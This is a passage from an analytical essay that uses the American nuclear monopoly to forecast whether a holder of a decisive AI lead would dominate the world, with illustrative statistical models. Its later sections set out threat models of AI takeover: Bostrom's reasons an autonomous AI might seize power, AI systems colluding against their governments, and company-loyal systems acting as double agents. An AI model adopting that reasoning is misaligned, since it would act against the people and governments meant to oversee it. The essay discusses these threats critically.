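If *u* is one in five, a class with a recorded rate of 80% has a true rate of 44%. Nobody knows the value of *u*, and it must differ between periods. It is probably very low for sixteenth-century sea captains and much higher for governments whose archives are open.

The historical record overrepresents conquerors, which favours the pessimist. The optimist's list of restrained great powers is biased the other way, as is any list of famous near misses. The American monopoly is famous partly because the United States did not use its four-year lead to build an empire. If it had, history books would record the episode as a conquest, and no one would cite it as a puzzle.

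The remedy is to set the rule for including cases before looking at the outcomes. For instance, one could list every state whose military spending was at least three times that of its nearest rival, then look up what each did. Such a list would still over-represent states that kept spending records, but it would include cases where little happened. Kokotajlo's comparison needs the same treatment. Cortés should be compared with every European expedition that met a society with weaker weapons, including those that traded, settled quietly or turned back.

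### Partial pooling

Some scholars would reject this kind of comparison altogether. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center, Preble and Ruiz (2026) call it a categorical error to treat nuclear crises as interchangeable data points. They argue that the Cuban missile crisis took place under circumstances that will never recur, and that what particular leaders thought and feared decided the outcome. They are right that counting crises leaves most of this out. But people who cite the 1940s as a lesson for the future already assume that different cases have something in common, so the useful question is how much they have in common.

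*Partial pooling* is a statistical method for taking a position between the extremes. With no pooling, we estimate each class from its own members alone. With complete pooling, we put all the cases together and give every class the same rate. Partial pooling pulls each class's rate towards the shared one, and pulls hardest on classes with few members. A simple version is

estimate = (*s* + *k* × *m*) / (*n* + *k*)

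Here *s* is how many members of the class exploited their advantage, *n* is how many members the class has, and *m* is the rate of exploitation across all classes combined. *k* reflects how similar we think the classes are. If *k* is 5, the shared rate counts for as much as five extra cases in each class.

Taking the four classes with the fairer rule for dominant powers, 8 of 21 cases were exploitation, so *m* is 38%.

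| Class | Own record only (*k* = 0) | *k* = 5 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear states with non-nuclear rivals | 0% | 14% | 32% |
| Small forces with better weapons | 100% | 61% | 42% |
| Attacks on weapons programmes | 60% | 49% | 40% |
| Dominant powers, whatever they did | 50% | 43% | 39% |

At *k* = 5, the conquistadors' rate changes most, falling from 100% to 61%, because it comes from only three cases and starts furthest from the shared rate. The nine nuclear states outnumber the borrowed cases, so the nuclear estimate stays low.

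With dozens of classes, a statistician could estimate *k* from how much their records differ, but four classes give only a hint. If we hold the shared rate at 38%, these four records are about five times as probable with *k* at 5 as at 50, and about twice as probable with *k* at 1 as at 5. So the classes probably differ, and one class's record should change our estimates for the others only a little. This evidence is weakened further because people picked the cases partly for their vivid contrast.

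An actor that fits none of the classes gets the shared rate of 38%, with a wide margin because, at *k* = 5, the propensities of different classes typically lie about 20 percentage points above or below that rate. Adding the American monopoly as a case of restraint lowers the shared rate to 36%. Excluding the three conquistadors lowers it to 28%.

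## How far each side should change its mind about AI

How far the lesson of the 1940s applies to AI depends on whether the things that held the United States back would also hold back someone with a large lead in AI. Let *r*, the transfer, be the probability that the propensity at work in the 1940s also governs the AI case. If *r* is 1, the forecast from the American case applies to AI unchanged, and if *r* is 0, we keep whatever we believed about AI before considering that case.

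Nobody can measure *r*, but it depends mostly on how closely the two situations match in who holds the advantage, how much harm using it would do, how fast the holder and its rivals can produce or copy the technology, and whether the rivals can see when the lead becomes decisive.

### The holder

The closest match to Truman's government would be another elected one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads in superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that democracies need to keep a healthy lead. His plan relies on democracies not abusing that advantage, and the nuclear monopoly is the closest thing we have to a test of whether they would. But Schweller's argument about democratic restraint applies only when the opponent is strong, and a government with a decisive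 lead in AI would face only weak opponents.

A company might achieve AI dominance before any government does. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. She thinks a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in capability once AI systems greatly speed up AI research. The police and the armed forces might then depend on one company's systems for protection, even against that company. If the company had trained those systems to obey its chief executive, they would be like double agents inside the government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military.

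Such a company would lack much of what may have restrained Truman. He had to think about voters, and he would have needed Congress to pay for a long war. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies with American presidents, who can order a nuclear launch on their own authority. In both cases, one person can make a decision that might harm millions. If Truman's personal aversion to the bomb explains much of the restraint of the 1940s, the comparison is worrying, because nobody chooses a chief executive for having that aversion.

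But a company is subject to a government. In Grace's 2014 reading group, Christiano argued that a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to seize other people's. He also thought that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. By the same reasoning, a company with a budget of $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump. One reader of Cotra's essay expects governments to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. Dominant AI would then belong to a state, as the bomb did, though the reader worries about how much control the executive branch would have.

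### The harm from using the advantage

Bostrom argued that a bloodless first strike would be far more tempting than nuclear war. He also imagined a leader so advanced that it could use brilliantly designed propaganda to persuade most people in other countries that the world should unite, and so get those countries to disarm. If the aim were a fair world government, he wasn't sure there would be a convincing moral objection. We can learn very little from American horror at mass killing in the 1940s about how a government would treat an option like that.

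But a leader in AI would face rivals with nuclear weapons, which Truman did not before 1949. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay of self-described quick thoughts, the leader could destroy a rival's weapons before launch, intercept them afterwards, or keep the rival from launching them, through persuasion or by making only small demands. Destroying them would mean finding and hitting silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines almost simultaneously. Intercepting them is enormously expensive. The United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors in space to reliably stop a single North Korean missile of one type. Even by the Trump administration's optimistic estimate, its planned missile shield would take three years to build, which would give rivals time to add warheads.

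The essay concludes that the United States probably could not overcome China's nuclear deterrent, because China could use its own AI industry to keep the deterrent working. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers would be more vulnerable, partly because their economies would fall so far behind. These are one writer's guesses, but they suggest that the losses from using an AI lead could range from almost none to catastrophic, depending on the rival.

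How large a lead a side needs before it will strike also depends on the losses it will accept. A commenter on the essay pointed out that AI systems destroyed in a war could be restored from backups, so an AI might accept losing 99% of its own side if the enemy lost everything. The author agreed that actors who tolerate losses need a much smaller lead before they are willing to strike, while a democracy would want to be nearly certain of avoiding catastrophe.

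### Copying, production and visibility

Two years after Hiroshima, the United States had 13 bombs. An AI developer can run as many copies of a finished system as its computers can handle, so production would not limit it in the same way it limited Truman.

Rivals might also be able to copy a leading AI model. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to spot crossing a border, but that almost nothing can stop an AI model from spreading once its developer has released it openly. A developer can keep its model secret, but the secret could still leak. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including a study of the Manhattan Project by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord concluded that key ideas would get out even with security as tight as at Los Alamos,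 and that rival teams would stay close behind.

An AI lead may therefore be much shorter than 49 months, and its holder would probably know that. Truman's advisers mostly thought they had years, which made waiting seem low-risk. If an AI lead had a one-in-six chance of ending each month, it would last six months on average and have only an 11% chance of surviving for a year. Under the earlier figures, an attack has a 20% chance of success now and a 30% chance after a year if the lead survives, so waiting a year would cut the chance of success from 20% to about 3%. A leader who wants to dominate should not wait that long. Waiting a few weeks might still be sensible, because an AI lead could grow more in a month than the American arsenal did in a year.

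Everyone could see that the United States had the bomb, because it had destroyed two cities. There may be no such moment with AI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that no single threshold for superintelligence would give supremacy to whoever crossed it a week early, because supremacy depends on the gap in capability. A leader might not notice when it became able to dominate, and its rivals might think it was close to that point even if it wasn't.

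That changes who is under pressure to act. IAPS thinks China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. Hatz describes a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the infrastructure it requires. In the 1940s, the United States was the main country tempted to strike before it was too late. In an AI race, the country that is behind may be more tempted, and a leading country that expects sabotage would have a reason to strike that has little to do with wanting to rule the world.

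### Why an AI system might not hold back

An AI system acting on its own resembles Truman less than any other holder of a decisive advantage. Bostrom lists several things that can keep human organisations from using such an advantage, and argues that they might not restrain an AI.

People and governments usually get less and less benefit from extra resources, so a person won't normally bet everything she owns on an even chance of doubling it, and a state won't risk all its territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much. On average, either bet would leave the gambler with what she started with. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent to these bets, and would accept either one if the odds were slightly better.

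People also don't always choose the option with the best expected result. They avoid risks, settle for what is good enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or do what their job seems to require. They hesitate to do something irreversible that nobody has done before, because they know that revolutions often disappoint the people who start them. A superintelligence might see the consequences more clearly and hesitate less.

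People who help seize power also risk being shut out by their own allies. Bostrom imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then do the same to the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five to the remaining fifteen. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. A single AI system has no fellow conspirators to fear, and the same may be true of a human leader with an AI workforce, who would need far fewer people to go along with a plan.

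The 1940s provide evidence for only some of the reasons on this list. Truman's private remarks about women and children suggest a moral limit, and the planners worried about cost and uncertainty. But fear of a coup by their own allies after victory does not seem to have held American leaders back. So even a complete explanation of the monopoly would leave part of Bostrom's argument untested.

But Bostrom mostly describes what an AI *need not* have, which is no reason to expect an AI to lack it. Developers could train a system to refuse certain actions whatever the benefit. They could also build one that looks for good actions within a limited task and has no goals about the world as a whole, although a user might still give it such goals. Clearer foresight can discourage a grab for power as well as encourage one, since an AI that predicted well would see when its plan was going to fail. Grace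 adds that even an extremely capable AI might not be a single actor, because different people could control different copies of it. Cotra is less comforted by this because she thinks AI systems in the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments even if the systems had different goals.

Good values would not guarantee restraint either. In Grace's reading group, one participant complained that the theory of a singleton assumes selfish AIs. Another replied that even an AI that only wanted to prevent murder and the destruction of society would find it useful to stay in ultimate control, though it might rarely intervene. Similarly, Bertrand Russell wanted to threaten the Soviet Union to prevent a worse war. Optimists are too quick to assume that an actor with decent motives would leave an advantage unused.

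The reply to Bostrom shows that we can't assume an AI would be unrestrained, but it gives us no reason to think an AI would have Truman's restraints. So *r* should be low for an AI acting on its own. We have to base our expectations of such a system on evidence about AI systems, and very little on the 1940s.

### The current dispute over the nuclear analogy

Gibbons writes that people have compared AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that the comparison with nuclear weapons seems to have prevailed. It has also drawn much criticism. Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian report, summarises a September 2026 analysis in *Foreign Affairs* that describes four differences. Inspectors can count bomb materials, but people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built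 the bomb. AI has uses in nearly every sector. And no event like Hiroshima has turned AI's dangers from theory into indisputable fact.

Most of this criticism is about whether nuclear treaties and inspections are a good model for governing AI, not whether a leader would hold back. Still, some of the differences between the bomb and AI affect *r*. If horror at Hiroshima restrained Americans, the holder of a technology that has caused no such horror may not feel the same restraint. AI's wider range of uses matters even more. A president who wanted to exploit the bomb would have had to issue an ultimatum or order an attack. A leader in AI could outgrow its rivals for years, take one small concession at a time, and end up dominant without ever making a decision comparable to the one Truman declined to make.

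The analogy also has defenders. A paper on international security hosted by OpenAI calls the first years of the Cold War perhaps the closest historical parallel, but says that both AI progress and its political effects are very uncertain. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, likes the strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, and thinks the AI race may be less stable than Cold War deterrence. But that image describes two rivals who can destroy each other, so it fits the Cold War after the monopoly better than the four years when only the United States had the bomb.

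Hatz gives the most thorough defence of comparing AI to nuclear weapons. She accepts most of the differences that critics list, but finds that researchers often use the comparison for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be very similar. They use it to find concepts for describing rivalry, to learn which policies failed, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. For example, one study in her review concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. AI diplomats can use that lesson even if the two technologies have little in common.

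But none of these uses is a forecast. We can infer from American restraint that the leader in AI is less likely to dominate only if the causes of restraint are similar in both cases, and critics of the analogy have the better argument on that point. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* reports that experts and officials look to the American monopoly, among other episodes, for lessons about superintelligence. A lesson about how governments misjudge a rival's progress, or how an offer to share control can fail, requires much less similarity between the two cases than a lesson about willingness to dominate.

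Advanced AI may not have a single holder. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether AI with general human-level abilities would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power in more hands. If it mainly spreads destructive power, the American nuclear monopoly is the wrong precedent for both arguments.

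### Combining the discounts

We can now put doubt about American ability (*q*) together with doubt about transfer (*r*). Since the 1940s propensity governs the AI case with probability *r*,

forecast for AI = *r* × updated forecast + (1 − *r*) × prior forecast

The prior probability of exploitation is 50%, which comes from giving equal weight to the earlier hypotheses A (exploitation 80% of the time) and B (20% of the time). The updated forecast already accounts for doubt about American ability through the formula 1 − *qp*.

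| Ability (*q*) | Forecast if *r* = 1 | Forecast if *r* = 0.5 | Forecast if *r* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 41% | 46.4% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 47% | 48.8% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 49% | 49.6% |

If we are certain that the United States could have dominated and that its propensity carries over to AI, the forecast falls by 18 percentage points. If each claim has an even chance of being true, it falls by 3 points. If each has a one-in-five chance, it falls by 0.4 points, which is too small to matter.

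All the inputs are illustrative, but the way they interact is worth knowing. With these two hypotheses and even starting odds,

fall in the forecast = 18 points × *r* × *q*/(2 − *q*)

Halving *r* halves the effect. Halving *q* from 1 to 0.5 cuts it by two thirds, so doubt about ability reduces the effect more than the same doubt about transfer. Historians can at least reduce the doubt about *q* by studying war plans and stockpiles, but they can't determine *r* from archives because it partly depends on technology that doesn't exist yet.

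The starting belief matters more than *q* or *r*. With *q* at 0.5 and *r* at 1, a pessimist who was 90% sure of A moves from 74% to 71%, and an optimist who was 90% sure of B moves from 26% to 24%. The gap between them narrows only from 48 points to 47. To settle their disagreement, they should spend most of their time on why they started so far apart.

Estimating *r* is easier if we divide it by the reason for American restraint. Suppose the United States could have dominated, and that its main reason for holding back was the losses it expected from a war (50% probability), horror at mass killing (30%) or unwillingness to rule other nations (20%). For a bloodless AI advantage, those reasons might carry over with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 70%, respectively. Then *r* is 0.05 + 0.06 + 0.14, or 0.25. For an AI advantage that could be used only by risking nuclear retaliation, the probabilities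 might be 80%, 60% and 70%, which makes *r* 0.72. At *q* = 0.5, the forecast is 48.5% in the first case and 45.7% in the second.

The monopoly is therefore more informative about AI leads that would be terrible to use than about leads that would be easy to use, which are the ones Bostrom worries about most.

The calculation also assumes that we should return to 50% if the 1940s propensity does not carry over. A pessimist may object that AI differs from the bomb in ways that should make exploitation more likely than in a typical case, if using an AI advantage has fewer downsides and its holder has fewer scruples. If we accept this and use 70% for the part that does not carry over, the forecast becomes 57% with *q* and *r* both at 0.5. Without the American evidence it would have been 60%, so the case still lowers the forecast by 3 points. The increase above 50% comes entirely from Bostrom's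 theoretical reasons, which his critics can dispute without discussing 1947.

### What consistency requires of each side

American restraint is weaker evidence that powerful countries behave responsibly if the monopoly was never decisive. Optimists who cite that restraint therefore undermine their own case if they also argue that 13 bombs could not have beaten the Soviet Union. Someone who puts *q* at 0.2 can lower a 50% forecast only to 48%, even if *r* is 1. The optimist who started at 26% would end at 25%.

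An optimist who believes the sceptical history would do better to argue that domination is hard than to rely on the argument from good character. If the only country with atomic bombs could not impose its will on its main rival, a leader in AI might not be able to either. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates the claim that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive advantage from the claim that the United States can get one soon enough to justify the investment, and doubts the second. Being much more powerful than an opponent has often not been enough to dominate it. His most extreme example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal inhabited by at most a few hundred people with Stone Age technology. They have often met outsiders with violence, and no modern state has found a morally acceptable way to impose its will on them. The comparison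 is odd because nobody has much to gain by trying, which Mateusz partly concedes.

This argument can support a fairly low forecast of domination. Someone who gives the leader in AI a 30% chance of being able to dominate, and a 50% chance of doing so if able, puts the chance of domination at 15%. But Mateusz warns that racing for an advantage that turns out to be unreachable could still leave both countries worse off, in a standoff like the Cold War. He also thinks an AI might be able to take over or badly destabilise civilisation even if no government could use it to secure lasting dominance.

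If people who stress the risk cite the monopoly as proof that a lead of a few years can be decisive, they also have to count what the United States did with it as evidence about willingness to dominate. At *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 1, the pessimist who started at 74% should come down to 65%, a meaningful drop that still leaves domination more likely than not.

Pessimists can answer that American restraint was genuine but depended on the losses a nuclear war would bring, which AI might remove. This answer implies a high *q* and a low *r*, and at *q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.25, the pessimist's forecast falls only to 72%. The position is coherent, because a technology could give its owner similar power with much smaller losses. Bostrom's argument has roughly this form, but it is more careful because he doubts whether the American advantage was already decisive.

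But risk proponents can't defend a low *r* just by saying that AI is nothing like a bomb, because they would also lose their precedent for a decisive lead. They need to explain why the relation between a technological lead and power carries over to AI while the restraint does not. Some of the differences also work against them, since a leader in AI would face nuclear-armed rivals and its secrets might leak within months. If they say that AI will overcome these obstacles because it will be so much more powerful than the bomb, they are relying on a prediction about AI that the monopoly does little to support.

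### Claims that the case refutes

Although the monopoly changes careful forecasts very little, it does rule out some of the sweeping claims that people make about it.

The first country to get a revolutionary weapon does not automatically end up ruling the world. The United States was the only country with the bomb for 49 months and did not, whether because of weakness or restraint. The claim that whoever first builds superintelligence will rule the world therefore needs separate arguments that they could and that they would choose to.

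Musk's claim that the United States could have subjugated anyone without losing soldiers is also wrong, because American planners expected the Soviet army to take most of Western Europe. One can still argue that the United States would eventually have won, but not without losing soldiers.

The American case also contradicts some comforting generalisations. A democracy can be willing to use a terrible new weapon, since the United States used two within a month of the first test. Its senior officials can contemplate preventive war, since the Joint Chiefs put the idea to Truman in 1947. And the holder of a lead can fail to see that it is about to end, as the American forecasts of the Soviet bomb showed.
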